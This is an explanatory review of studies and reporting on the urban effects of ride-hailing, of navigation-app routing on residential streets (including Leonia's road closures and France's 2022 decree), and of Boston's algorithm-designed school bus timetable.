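Ride-hailing lets a restaurant far from a subway station attract customers who neither live nearby nor have a car, so its owner can move to a street with lower rents. Norris and Xiong (2023), in *Ride-Sharing and the Geography of Consumption Industries*, compared cities before and after Uber arrived and also used the exact boundaries of its service areas. They found that Uber caused large growth in nightlife, food, recreation and retail businesses, which they attribute to cheaper travel.

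Gorback (2020), in *Your Uber Has Arrived*, studied where restaurants opened in 34 large American metropolitan areas. In the study, a zip code is hard to reach if the average resident takes longer than the median time to get to a restaurant there by public transport. After UberX arrived, restaurant numbers in these zip codes grew by about 10 per cent a year instead of 6. They had started with about 14 restaurants each, so the difference is roughly six extra restaurants a year for every ten zip codes. Dentists and dry cleaners, which depend less on how people travel, increased much less, which makes a general boom in these neighbourhoods a less likely explanation.

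New York had a similar shift in travel. According to Gorback's digest for the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, also called *Your Uber Has Arrived*, monthly taxi and Uber trips starting outside Manhattan rose from about 2 million to 3 million between April 2014 and June 2015, while those starting in Manhattan stayed at around 15 million. The digest also reports that carbon monoxide, much of which comes from vehicles, rose by 9 to 11 per cent after UberX entered American cities, while fine particles, which come mostly from other sources, did not rise.

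Gorback's restaurant figures compare neighbourhoods within a city, so they would rise if a restaurant opened in Queens instead of Manhattan, even though the city as a whole gained nothing. *Do ridesharing services increase alcohol consumption?* (Teltser, Lennon and Burgdorf, 2021) compared whole metropolitan areas and found that UberX raised employment at full-service restaurants by only 1.2 per cent, with no clear change in total earnings. At bars, employment rose by 3.5 per cent and earnings by 3.7 per cent. Ride-hailing probably created new business for bars, but it may mostly have changed which neighbourhoods restaurants opened in.

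Restaurants also had to compete with Uber and Lyft for staff. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Noted* describes research by Jiwoong Shin and colleagues on Austin, Texas, where negative restaurant reviews increased after the two companies arrived. The researchers attribute this to waiters leaving to drive, which increased staff turnover and made service worse. This is evidence from one city, but people forecasting changes to the taxi business would probably not have considered restaurant service.

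### House prices and rents

If a neighbourhood becomes easier to reach, more people want to live there. Gorback found that house prices in hard-to-reach areas rose by about 4 per cent and rents by 1 per cent, relative to other areas. Gorback then used an economic model to estimate how much residents gained each month after accounting for these changes.

| Running total of monthly gain, hard-to-reach areas | Homeowners | Renters |
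|---|---|---|
| Cheaper and quicker travel | $55 | $52 |
| After changes in house prices and rents | $96 | $24 |
| After new restaurants and other attractions | $101 | $26 |

Higher rents cost renters more than half of what they gained from easier travel. Owners gained from both easier travel and higher home values. The table doesn't include the higher price a renter would face when buying a home.

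Agarwal, Alok and colleagues (2024), in *Transportation Technology and Gentrification*, found much larger effects and concluded that some residents were worse off overall. They studied urban and suburban zip codes from 2009 to 2019. After ride-hailing arrived, urban house prices rose by 9 per cent and rents by 6 per cent. The number of high-income households rose by 3.5 per cent, while that of low-income households fell slightly. They argue that young, well-paid people use ride-hailing most, so it draws them to cheaper neighbourhoods next to rich ones.

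The effect on existing residents depended on whether they owned a home. Homeowners were no more likely to move away, and their rate of late debt payments fell by about 36 per cent. Among residents who did not own a home, moves out of the area rose by 11 per cent and late payments by 42 per cent.

The effects may not have been this large. Ride-hailing accounted for only 0.4 per cent of trips in the United States in 2022, according to *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* (Hall, 2026). Yet the 9 per cent rise in house prices is slightly more than the 8 per cent that other researchers attributed to New York's Second Avenue subway extension. On a rent of $1,500, a 6 per cent rise is $90 a month, well above Gorback's estimate of what renters gained from easier travel. Well-paid people had also been moving into American city centres for years. If that trend sped up at about the time Uber arrived,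 an estimate of Uber's effect based on comparing cities with suburbs would include part of the trend's effect.

Gorback also found no sign that population, earnings or education changed in the hard-to-reach areas. Agarwal and colleagues studied dense urban neighbourhoods, many with good public transport, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. *Externalities of the Sharing Economy*, another study of UberX, found that prices and rents rose most where public transport was good.

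Agarwal and colleagues' best evidence comes from Austin, where urban rents fell by about 2 per cent after Uber and Lyft suspended service in May 2016. This drop supports the claim that ride-hailing pushed rents up, but it is only a third as large as the rise they found nationally.

### Buses and trains

A ride-hailing car can replace a bus trip or take someone to a station. In *Is Uber a substitute or complement for public transit?* (2018), Hall, Palsson and Price compared American transit agencies before and after Uber arrived. They found that Uber raised ridership at the average agency by about 5 per cent after two years. The increase was larger in big cities and for small agencies. Small agencies have few routes and their buses may stop running early, so a passenger who can get a ride home after the last bus has more reason to take the bus on the way out.

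*Does Uber reduce public transit ridership?* (Grant and Sturgeon, 2024) found the opposite. It used a decade of hourly records from individual routes in the San Francisco Bay Area and found large immediate losses of passengers, as well as long-term losses of more than 10 per cent year over year.

*Substitution or Complement?* (Jin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) classified 16.9 million ride-hailing trips made in Shanghai in September 2022, using a route planner to find the best public transport alternative for each. In the main analysis, a ride counted as replacing public transport if the alternative met limits on walking, extra time, transfers and cost, such as no more than 400 metres on foot and 15 extra minutes. About 9 per cent of rides met this definition, mostly in the city centre. Another 9 per cent took passengers to or from public transport, more often in the suburbs. These were identified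 from the destinations passengers had typed in, such as a particular station entrance. The remaining 82 per cent or so had no comparable alternative.

The share of replacements ranged from 5 to 22 per cent when Jin and colleagues changed the limits. They also report that rides to and from stations had become much more common than in earlier studies. But a study of Shanghai in 2016 had put these at 5 per cent of rides in urban areas and 10 per cent in the suburbs, so their 9 per cent for the whole city may not be an increase. Their method can identify only the rides that public transport could have replaced, not whether the passengers would otherwise have taken the train.

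Uber can replace some train trips and still increase train ridership overall. Hall gives the example of a woman who sells her car because she can now order an Uber in an emergency. Suppose she makes 40 trips a month, 36 by train and four by Uber. If a survey asks about the Uber trips, she will truthfully say she would otherwise have taken the train, so it will record four lost train trips. But without Uber she would have kept her car and driven all 40 times, so the railway has gained 36 trips.

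This explains how surveys and ridership figures can differ, but only if people gave up their cars, and it is not clear that many did. Carnegie Mellon University's *How Have Uber and Lyft Affected U.S. Cities?* estimates that the two companies' arrival increased vehicle ownership by 0.7 per cent on average, while other studies have found a decrease or no change.

The average effect also differs between buses and trains. Cairncross and colleagues combined the results of 56 papers on ride-hailing's effects. Estimates for public transport ridership ranged from a 39 per cent fall to a 146 per cent rise, with an average close to zero. The average was a 4 per cent fall for buses and a 2 per cent rise for rail. A likely reason is that a car easily replaces a short bus trip, while a long train journey is often still worth making if a car can take the passenger to the station.

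They also studied Vancouver, where the provincial regulator kept ride-hailing out until January 2020. In 2012 it told Uber to charge at least $75 a ride, whatever the distance. It did this to protect the taxi industry, not because of buses or traffic, which makes Vancouver a useful comparison. The researchers built a "synthetic Vancouver", a weighted average of other cities whose transit ridership had followed Vancouver's before 2013. Uber then entered those cities but not Vancouver, so the later gap in ridership estimates Uber's effect. The estimated effect was between a 1.3 per cent fall and a 4.1 per cent rise. That makes a large loss unlikely in a medium-sized North American city, though the Bay Area could still have lost as many passengers as Grant and Sturgeon found.

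### Road deaths and drinking

Ride-hailing could reduce road deaths by giving drunk people another way home, or increase them by putting more cars on the road. Barrios and colleagues compared fatal crashes in American cities before and after Uber or Lyft launched, using data up to the end of 2016. They found that deaths rose by about 3 per cent, with a similar rise among pedestrians and cyclists.

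They also found more driving, more delay and about 3 per cent more new car registrations. The increase in fatal crashes was concentrated in cities where more people had used public transport. These findings are consistent with passengers leaving buses and trains, drivers buying cars to carry them, and the extra traffic causing more crashes. They found no fall in drunk-driving deaths to offset the increase.

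Anderson and Davis (2021) reached the opposite conclusion in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*. Uber gave them monthly trip counts for every census tract (an area of about 4,000 people) outside New York and Seattle. They estimated that ride-hailing had reduced alcohol-related road deaths in the United States by 6.1 per cent and all road deaths by 4.0 per cent. In a later version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023), they estimated that all road deaths had fallen by 5.4 per cent in areas where Uber operates.

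Much of the disagreement probably comes from relying on launch dates, which do not show how much people use the service. Erhardt and colleagues made the same objection to a congestion study. Anderson and Davis found that launch dates explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in Uber use across places and months. When they repeated their analysis with launch dates alone, some estimates were positive and others negative, and none was statistically significant. Barrios and colleagues also tried to measure use through Google searches for Uber and Lyft, a much rougher measure than trips, and still found more deaths.

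Anderson and Davis relied on data that Uber chose to release, and the areas where Uber grew fastest may have become safer for other reasons. Still, the reductions were concentrated at night and at weekends, when drunk driving is most common, and a general improvement in road safety would not explain that pattern. Cairncross and colleagues reviewed 12 papers on road deaths, with estimates ranging from a 25 per cent fall to a 3 per cent rise. The average, a 5.4 per cent fall, is not statistically significant. A small reduction in deaths looks more likely than an increase, but the question is still open.

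People who can get home safely may also drink more. Teltser and colleagues used surveys from 2009 to 2017 of Americans aged 21 to 64 and found that UberX raised the total number of drinks by 5.4 per cent, or only about 0.7 of a drink per person a month on top of 12.9. The increase was 7.4 per cent among people aged 21 to 34, whose binge drinking rose by 9.5 per cent. The effect was larger where public transport was weaker, as one would expect if people had been drinking less because they had no safe way home.

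Extra drinking may help explain why studies of drunk driving disagree. Friends might go out because most of them can take an Uber, but one of them might still drive home. Someone else might drive to a bar planning to leave the car there, then decide after several drinks to drive home. Zhou (2020), in *Ride-Sharing, Alcohol Consumption, and Drunk Driving*, also found more binge drinking after Uber arrived, but no change in drunk driving or in how many days people drank. Any reduction in road deaths from ride-hailing would have to be weighed against the harm from heavier drinking.

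### Travel that people had been going without

People had wanted to make some of the new trips before but could not afford or arrange them. In New York, Lam, Liu and Hui (2021) found in *The geography of ridesharing* that ride-hailing took a larger share of business from taxis in neighbourhoods far from Midtown Manhattan or from jobs. Yellow cabs had rarely looked for passengers there.

*The Demand for Mobility* (Christensen, Nino and Osman, 2023) gives more direct evidence from an experiment in Cairo. The experiment gave randomly chosen Uber riders large discounts for about three months and compared them with riders who paid the normal fare. Riders who got half-price trips used Uber more than four times as much, and their total travel by all means rose by more than 40 per cent, so they were not only switching from buses and taxis. Women, who had travelled less to begin with and considered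 public transport unsafe, responded more strongly than men.

Hall reports the researchers' estimate that halving the price of ride-hailing would bring consumers benefits worth 6.1 per cent of GDP. But everyone in the Cairo experiment already used Uber, so it can't show how people without smartphones or much money would respond. The discount also went to too few people to affect traffic much. If all of Cairo's riders got it, the extra cars would slow everyone down and cancel part of the gain.

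Some governments have responded to the extra traffic by taxing rides. Hall cites a count of 51 such taxes in the United States, and two studies which found that passengers bear most of the cost. People with few cars and poor public transport keep paying because they have no good alternative, and one of the studies found that minority neighbourhoods pay a disproportionate share for this reason. A tax meant to reduce congestion can therefore fall most heavily on the people who gained most from the access that ride-hailing provides.

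### Taxi drivers and the medallion crash

The number of people in the United States with income from ride-hailing work rose from about 200,000 in 2013 to more than 1.2 million in 2019, according to NBER's *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment* (2024). *Drivers of Disruption?* (Berger, Chen and Frey, 2017) found that after Uber arrived, employment at conventional taxi firms did not fall, but their employed drivers earned less per hour.

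People who owned taxi licences had more to lose. Many cities limited the number of taxis, which made each licence valuable. Cairncross and colleagues report that Vancouver charged 522 Canadian dollars for a licence, while access to one sold for about 800,000 on the secondary market. Uber could erase much of that value even if every taxi stayed on the road, because it ended the scarcity that owners had paid for.

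In New York, a taxi licence is called a medallion. Brian Rosenthal of The New York Times reported in 2019 that medallion prices had risen from about $200,000 in 2002 to more than $1 million in 2014, although drivers' incomes had barely changed. He found that industry leaders had driven up prices and that lenders had given drivers, many of them immigrants, loans they had little chance of repaying. Some borrowers paid only interest. The city had promoted medallions as an investment and earned money from selling them. Prices collapsed after 2014, and by 2018 many medallions sold for $200,000 or less. More than 950 owners had filed for bankruptcy by the time his investigation appeared.

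Uber and Lyft took passengers from yellow cabs, which reduced what a medallion could earn. But most of the rise in medallion prices happened before the apps had much of the market, so they cannot have caused the bubble. To separate the apps' effect from the bubble's, one has to estimate what a medallion would have been worth without either. Suppose it earned its owner $20,000 a year after costs. A buyer who wanted a 10 per cent return would pay $200,000, and one who accepted 5 per cent because interest rates had fallen would pay $400,000. On these invented figures, reckless lending and speculation would account for the fall from $1 million to $400,000, and competition from the apps for the fall from $400,000 to $200,000.

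The loans also made the crash more harmful. Owners without debt lost an investment but could keep driving and keep the fares, while an owner who had borrowed $600,000 still had to repay it from lower earnings. In November 2021, the city and the largest lender agreed to reduce many of these debts to $200,000. The city would pay $30,000 of that and guarantee the remaining $170,000.

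## Navigation apps and residential streets, 2013 to 2026

Uber and Lyft drivers often follow a route an app chooses, and many private motorists now do the same. The National dates the change to about 2013, when navigation apps got better at steering drivers around jams as they formed. By 2015, 90 per cent of Americans with smartphones used them for driving directions at least some of the time, according to a Pew survey cited by Route Fifty. Since then, residents of many towns have complained about *cut-through traffic*, meaning drivers who use local streets only to get past a jam on a bigger road.

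### How an app picks a route

Navigation companies keep the details of their routing software secret, but the principle is well known. An app's map divides the road network into short segments, and the software estimates how long each will take to drive, largely from the speeds of other users' phones. The app adds up the expected times for a route's segments and junctions, and normally recommends the route with the lowest total for the individual driver.

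More is known about Waze, which Google bought in 2013, because volunteers edit its map. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets* describes how these volunteers sort roads into classes, from freeways and major highways down to primary streets and ordinary streets. One long-standing editor says that Waze then uses A* search, a refinement of Dijkstra's method. For each junction, A* adds the travel time from the start to an estimate of the time left to the destination. It checks the junctions with the lowest totals first, so it examines few roads that lead the wrong way.

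Suppose a commuter can drive 9 kilometres on an expressway or 6 kilometres through a residential area at 30 kilometres an hour. The residential route takes 12 minutes. The expressway takes 6 minutes at 90 kilometres an hour, but 18 minutes if a crash slows traffic to 30. Once expressway traffic slows below 45 kilometres an hour, the residential route is faster and a navigation app recommends it.

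This sum does not measure whether the residential streets are suitable for the extra traffic. A school or a steep hill matters only if it slows cars down. The sum also leaves out the delay that the driver causes to other people, which is *q* × *t*′(*q*) in Wardrop's problem. During wildfires near Los Angeles in 2017, some apps directed drivers towards the danger because the roads there were empty, according to *You Can Get There From Here* in Communications of the ACM.

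Road classes do not solve this problem. Camille Combe, who co-wrote a report on urban congestion, told AlgorithmWatch that Waze does not distinguish streets leading to schools or hospitals from other urban streets. The editor added that Waze ignores speed limits when it estimates travel times. Drivers who kept to the 130 km/h limit on French motorways saw their estimated arrival times get later, because Waze had assumed a higher speed. If that is right, a residential street where people speed will appear faster than it is at the legal limit and attract more traffic.

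### What happens as more drivers use apps

Much of the modelling comes from Alexandre Bayen's group at the University of California, Berkeley. *Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications* (Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen, 2016) divides drivers in Los Angeles into two types. Drivers with an app take the fastest route on any kind of road. The others know little about small streets or current conditions, so they favour highways and main roads. The group's slides, *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Applications* (2017), explain that app users reach equilibrium when none of them can find a faster route, and other drivers reach it when none of them can find one that seems better. The researchers then varied the *adoption rate*, the share of drivers who follow a given navigation service, using one service to represent all the apps.

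As more drivers used apps, average travel time and total vehicle miles fell. Too many drivers had crowded onto the highways without apps, so it helped to move traffic closer to the user equilibrium, in which no driver can save time by changing routes. But this shift also increased traffic in the cities beside the highways, and the paper estimated that apps could add 340,000 vehicle miles on local roads.

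This can happen when only a minority of drivers use an app. In a model of Pasadena in *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017), travel times on the I-210 freeway and the main roads beside it became equal once about 17 per cent of drivers used an app. Cabannes examined one trip across Los Angeles in a doctoral thesis from Bayen's group, *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic* (2022). A side road saved app users time on that trip until about 35 per cent of drivers had an app, by which point drivers on other trips had filled the road.

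Those models spread average flows over the network and leave out queues that grow backwards and block the road behind them. Bayen's group also used Aimsun, a commercial traffic simulator, to model a freeway after an accident, first with no drivers using apps and then with 20 per cent using them. With the apps, so many cars tried to leave that queues at the exits made congestion on the freeway worse, and the side streets and their junctions jammed. In a simulation of the I-210, Cabannes found that the apps' predictions got worse once more than 30 per cent of drivers used them, unless the apps allowed for the effect of their own advice. Merton's account of self-defeating predictions would suggest the same result.

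Whether apps help or harm traffic overall therefore depends on the roads and the situation. Cabannes tested two versions of the network in Braess's paradox. As app use rose, every driver's trip got faster in one version and slower in the other. In a 2018 article by Alexis Madrigal for The Atlantic, republished by Route Fifty, Bayen said that nobody had yet worked out the net effect on a whole region, and called it "an open problem".

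### Evidence from real streets

Cabannes also looked for the effect in traffic records. At one exit from the I-210 in Arcadia, near Los Angeles, the number of cars leaving the freeway in weekday peak hours tripled between 2014 and 2017. Travel times on parallel local routes rose by about 20 per cent between 2014 and 2015, while freeway times hardly changed.

The spread of apps is a likely explanation, but there was no comparison group, and a new development or roadworks near the exit could also have added traffic. Roadside detectors count cars without recording where they came from or were going. Researchers need whole routes to identify cut-through traffic directly, and Cabannes did not have enough route data to measure the problem across a region.

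Most of the other evidence is anecdotal. Bayen's group collected dozens of complaints from residents around California. The complaints show that people noticed more cars, but not how many there were or why they came. Some figures in press reports are doubtful. The NZ Herald describes an increase of 45,000 cars a day on "some residential streets" in Brookhaven, a suburb of Atlanta. On a single street, that would be an extra car about every two seconds, day and night, so it is presumably a total for several streets. Population growth had already overwhelmed the main junctions nearby, and a city councilman said that the apps had given drivers options they would not otherwise have known about, but had not created the traffic.

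### Why engineers' predictions fail

Jane Macfarlane, who directs a research centre on smart cities at Berkeley, explained in IEEE Spectrum why cities are unprepared for such traffic. Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse* quotes her example of a small road that crosses a larger one. The engineer expected light traffic, based on how many people live nearby, and put stop signs only on the small road. When an app sends a stream of cars along the larger road, drivers on the small one cannot find a gap and their queue spills into neighbouring streets, even though the app users may still be saving time.

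The engineer's mistake is another example of what Merton called error, and it is hard to correct. Each company has data only from its own users, and Macfarlane says the companies don't share the data with each other or with city engineers. An engineer may therefore retime a signal for traffic that will soon go somewhere else. Waze is a partial exception, because it gives cities anonymised data in return for information about road closures and hazards. The National reports that more than 100 cities had joined the scheme.

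Many traffic engineers nevertheless thought that the apps did more good than harm. In a 2016 Washington Post report reprinted by the NZ Herald, they described the apps as a powerful way to get cars past bottlenecks, with trouble on side streets as a downside. Officials in Maryland and Washington, D.C., were using Waze's data to find potholes and traffic jams. Paul Silberman, a traffic engineer in Maryland, pointed out that people on side streets had complained about through traffic for years, but drivers used to learn shortcuts by word of mouth. Macfarlane agrees that live routing is necessary to manage congestion. The Los Angeles simulation supports the engineers, but they, like the residents, relied largely on experience rather than measurements.

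### False reports and speed bumps

From about 2014, some residents tried to keep traffic off their streets by sending false reports to the apps. A Maryland man named Connor counted a car every two seconds on his street, which had only one free lane between parked cars. He put out two plastic figures of children to warn drivers, but one was hit by a car and the other was stolen. He then reported accidents to Waze that had not happened. If this had worked, the cars would have moved to other people's streets, but within two weeks his reports stopped appearing on the map. A Waze spokeswoman said that the next ten drivers would report that there was no accident, and that the company suspends users it suspects of tampering.

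Nearby roadworks had caused the traffic. It fell when they ended, but Connor said it was still three or four times as heavy as before the roadworks. Some drivers had apparently kept using the shortcut.

Speed bumps work better because they change the street itself. Drivers slow down, their phones record the lower speeds, and the app begins to recommend another route. Fremont, near San Francisco, added speed bumps and stop signs, retimed its traffic lights and banned some turns in the evening rush. Berkeley put giant flowerpots in its junctions. In Portland, Oregon, barrels stopped drivers from using a cycle route to avoid roadworks, and a local publisher said the apps reacted quickly.

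These measures also slow the people who live there. Cabannes illustrates the delay with a simplified model of Fremont, in which commuters choose between the freeway and the local roads. With no restrictions, 80 per cent of them use the freeway, and both routes take 24 units of time. With the best restrictions available to the city in the model, 85 per cent use the freeway, which cuts the number of cut-through commuters by a quarter, but both routes take 25 units. Traffic can also move to neighbouring towns. The sociologist Antoine Courmont told AlgorithmWatch that this possibility makes some French councils hesitate to change their streets too much.

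### Leonia closes its streets

A town that bans through traffic can avoid installing speed bumps, which residents would also have to drive over. Leonia, a New Jersey borough of just under 10,000 people, is a mile west of the George Washington Bridge, and drivers had used it as a shortcut for decades. Its police chief said that apps were now sending thousands of cars a day through the town, more than his 18 officers could handle, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018). On 22 January 2018, Leonia closed about 60 streets to through traffic during the morning and evening rush hours. Residents got yellow tags for their cars. Other drivers could still enter if they had business in the town, but anyone passing through risked a $200 fine.

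The mayor, Judah Zeigler, said that far fewer cars were backing up on the streets. But the signs read "Do Not Enter", and they apparently deterred restaurant customers from other towns. The manager of one restaurant told WNYC, in *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* (2018), that non-residents could easily eat somewhere else. Some owners said their revenue had fallen by as much as 40 per cent. The Press Group's *Concerns over Leonia road closures* reports that Zeigler described their figures as anecdotal. A fair test would need to compare the change in their revenue with the change at similar businesses in another town over the same period. Still, Zeigler accepted, in a statement quoted by Metro's *NJ town near GWB rethinks non-resident driver ban*, that there seemed to be an "unintended negative consequence", and he promised friendlier signs.

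People in neighbouring Englewood had trouble with daily errands. One woman who lived on the boundary said Leonia police had stopped her three times and she feared a ticket for turning into her own street, according to The Press Group's *Controversial move to ban bridge traffic draws rebuke*. An Englewood business owner told Leonia's council that Leonia was losing her custom and that her own clients now took longer to reach her. The Associated Press (2018) reported that Weehawken, another New Jersey town, adopted a similar ban.

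Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer who commuted through Leonia, sued eight days after the closures began, and the state's transportation department later joined the case. On 30 August 2018, Judge Peter Bariso declared the ordinances void because they affected a state road, Grand Avenue, and Leonia had not obtained the department's approval (*Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*, Bariso, 2018). He also said the closures had clogged the state roads leading to the bridge, according to CBS New York's *Judge Rules Against Leonia, N.J.'s Controversial Street Signs*.

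Leonia tried again within three weeks, with one ordinance for 40 streets and another for the 20 that needed state approval. Rosa suggested speed bumps, one-way streets and four-way stops instead. In *Street fight moves back to court room*, she told Olohan that the borough preferred closures because they "are not inconvenient to their residents".

The state's transportation commissioner rejected the new ordinances in 2020, and a court upheld her decision in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 2022). She found that the closures would create more traffic problems and hazards. She also found, based on the state's traffic counts, that drivers leaving the highways to cut through Leonia did not cause its rush-hour traffic. The borough had relied heavily on a traffic report from 1998, about fifteen years before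 live routing became common.

The official finding contradicts the borough's explanation, and the age of its report suggests that at least part of the problem predated the apps. But the apps' effect remains unsettled, because Leonia argued that three years of traffic counts supported its case, and the judges considered only whether the commissioner's decision was reasonable.

### France's decree and other responses since 2022

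In August 2022, the French government issued a decree meant to "avoid encouraging massive use of secondary roads for through traffic". According to AlgorithmWatch, local authorities can use BD Topo, a national map database, to mark sections of secondary road that should not serve as relief routes. Navigation companies can look up these sections there, so a town no longer has to contact each company separately.

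It is unclear whether routes changed. In 2023, the mayor of Tremuson, a town of fewer than 2,200 people in western France, said that apps still sent cars and lorries through the centre as soon as traffic on the expressway slowed, and sometimes when there was hardly any congestion. AlgorithmWatch could not yet tell how much the decree would help. Researchers could test this by requesting the same trips from each app before and after a town registers its streets, at times when the main road is equally slow.

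Correcting the map can help. The town of Rungis, near Paris, asked for help with a junction that jammed every morning, and a volunteer editor found that Waze's street classifications did not reflect a new bypass. Six months after they began working together, some residents and shopkeepers saw an improvement, but others did not.

In the United States, towns have mostly continued to alter their streets. Hall Lane, a narrow road in Newtown, Connecticut, normally carries about 125 to 150 vehicles a day. When traffic was delayed on the nearby interstate, apps sent about 600 drivers down the lane, and some lorries and coaches got stuck. The town made the lane one-way, and its police chief said that neighbouring streets had not been affected so far. A state legislator proposed a law to stop apps from sending heavy vehicles onto local roads. Macfarlane told Communications of the ACM that she knew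 of no change to the routing software.

### House prices, pollution and public transport

Moving traffic from a busy street to a quiet one can do harm even if it saves time. In *Measuring and Mitigating Traffic Externalities*, Kashner and Ross (2024) ranked houses in Greater Boston by the number of car trips on their street. They estimated that an increase in traffic from the 25th percentile to the 75th lowers a house's price by 20 per cent, while adding the same number of trips to a street already at the 75th percentile lowers the price by only 2.7 per cent.

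For a $600,000 house, those losses come to $120,000 on the quieter street and about $16,000 on the busier one. If an app moves that many trips from the busier street to the quieter one, a homeowner on the quieter street loses much more than one on the busier street gains. The total effect depends on how many homes are on each street, and main roads often have more. Kashner and Ross calculated most of their traffic counts from the routes that people would be expected to take. Their figures measure the effect of traffic in general and do not separate out the part caused by apps.

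People's exposure to pollution also depends on how close the traffic is to their homes. In the Swiss canton of Uri, cars queue on the motorway outside the Gotthard tunnel, and navigation systems send some of them onto a smaller road through the villages. More than 3,000 people signed a petition for protection in 2023, and the canton has since closed some motorway entrances to discourage detours. *Who Breathes the Detour?* (Zeiter, Riehl and Kouvelas, 2026) simulates traffic and exhaust in six villages on a busy day in July 2024 and a quiet one in November. In three villages where the detour passes close to homes, residents' exposure to traffic pollution was substantially higher on the busy day.

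In a simulation of another village, Schattdorf, nitrogen dioxide around the houses fell when 5 per cent of vehicles could change route every six minutes. Higher shares made little further difference. The cars could switch only between streets inside the village, so the result applies only to spreading traffic that has already arrived. It comes from a single run, and Zeiter and colleagues show an hour they chose because the effect was clear. Their model assumes flat ground and no wind, although Schattdorf is in an Alpine valley, and they had no independent measurements to check it against.

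Navigation apps can also take cars off the road, because they make buses and trains easier to use. *Navigating Change* (Jerch, La Nauze and Peng, 2026) studied 128 public transport systems to which Google Maps added live vehicle positions at different times. Three years after the feature arrived, ridership per person was 14 per cent higher. Commuting surveys showed people switching from cars, and there were some signs of cleaner air. Ridership rose most in the most complicated networks, where passengers had most to gain from help. Operators may have supplied live data while improving their services in other ways, which could explain some of the increase, but the same information in other apps had much smaller effects.

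A Chilean bus app had a more mixed result. The University of Twente's *The effects of a real-time public transport information app on travel behaviour* found that 10.5 per cent of the bus passengers who used it changed their means of transport, and that buses gained three passengers for every two they lost. Google Maps extended live bus tracking to all of England in April 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google Maps brings real-time bus tracking to all of England*.

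The way an app calculates driving times may encourage people to drive. In *The potential impact of Google Maps on mode choices*, Peer, Tomori and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in Vienna, who thought that journeys took on average 2 to 11 per cent longer than Google Maps predicted. Peer and colleagues note that the app's estimates leave out the time needed to find a parking space. If parking takes ten minutes, a drive listed as 25 minutes takes 35, which is longer than a 30-minute train journey.

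## School bus schedules set by algorithm in Boston and Louisville, 2017 to 2024

In many American districts, school start times, which families have to follow, depend on the buses. Suppose three schools need 20 buses each. If they all start at 8:00, the district needs 60 buses. If they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, the same 20 buses can serve all three, as long as each trip and the drive to the next neighbourhood together fit into an hour. The district then needs 40 fewer buses and drivers, but some children start very early and others get home late.

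Teenagers complicate the choice of start times because their body clocks run late. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends that middle and high schools start at 8:30 a.m. or later. *Rural School Bus Routing and Scheduling* (2025) notes that staggered times can help districts follow this advice, but that the social drawbacks of changing school hours make it impractical for many. In large districts, buses also drive long distances empty between trips.

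### How the MIT method works

According to Newcomb's *The kids on the bus* (2019), Boston spent more per pupil on school buses in 2017 than any other American district. It had held a national competition for a better way to plan its routes, and Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sebastien Martin of MIT won. Their paper, *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (2019), describes the method, which uses ordinary optimisation rather than machine learning.

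The program assigns pupils to stops and joins the stops into routes, one school at a time. It draws up several plans for each school because the plan that uses the fewest buses for one school may require more buses across the city. For example, ten long routes need fewer buses than twelve short ones, but a bus that finishes a short route early can serve another school. The program then picks one plan per school and links the trips so that the city needs as few buses as possible.

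Boston first used the program in the summer of 2017 to plan routes for the existing start times. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, an account of the project, reports that the fleet shrank by 7 per cent. Newcomb puts the saving at $5 million and a million miles of driving. These are before-and-after comparisons, but buses are easy to count, and the district used the program again the next year.

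Start times are a harder problem, because the best time for one school depends on when the others start. Each pair of schools has an estimated bus cost for every combination of their start times. The program looks for a timetable that keeps the sum of these costs low across all pairs while meeting the district's other goals. Even with only three permitted times, 125 schools could have more than 10<sup>59</sup> timetables, so the program begins with one and keeps changing parts of it when that improves the result. This usually finds a good timetable, though not necessarily the best one.

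### Boston's timetable

Boston's school officials wanted teenagers to start later, more young children to finish before 4:00, and the burden of early starts to fall more evenly. They also wanted to save money, possibly as much as $15 million a year according to The Regulatory Review. The School Committee unanimously approved the plan on 6 December 2017. The plan gave new times to 105 of the city's 125 schools (Chakrabarti and Bruzek, 2017). The share of pupils in grades 7 to 12 starting at 8:00 or later would rise from 27 to 94 per cent (Associated Press, 2017).

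To keep bus costs down, officials moved younger children to earlier school hours. Some would start at 7:15 and finish at 1:15, according to Boston Magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won’t Change Start Times in 2018*. Jamaica Plain News named three schools in that neighbourhood alone that would start at least two hours earlier.

The superintendent, Tommy Chang, defended the plan as fairer. GBH (2017) reported that 10 per cent of white elementary pupils started before 8:00 under the old timetable, compared with 31 per cent of Black pupils and 27 per cent of Latino pupils. Under the new one, just under half of each group would have started that early. The plan would have made the groups equal by making early starts much more common in all three.

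Early start times burden some families more than others, even when they are shared equally. A well-paid parent can pay for childcare after a 1:15 p.m. dismissal, while a parent on hourly wages may have to give up a shift. The Boston branch of the civil rights organisation NAACP and other groups argued that the changes would disproportionately harm families of colour, according to Metro. One father told WHDH that a 2:00 p.m. dismissal would make it very hard for his wife to go back to work.

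Parents could have ended up paying for much of the city's saving. If a child finished school two hours earlier and care cost $10 an hour, the family would pay $3,600 over 180 school days. If about 4,200 children needed such care, their families would pay about $15 million, as much as the city's full saving. These prices are invented, and some families would save on care before school, but the district's bus budget includes neither the added cost of care nor the savings.

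Parents jeered Chang at a public meeting, and one told officials, "Your algorithm does not value our kids", according to a press report quoted by the parents' group QUEST. Chang withdrew the plan on 22 December, 16 days after the vote. He wrote that it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended", according to the Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018).

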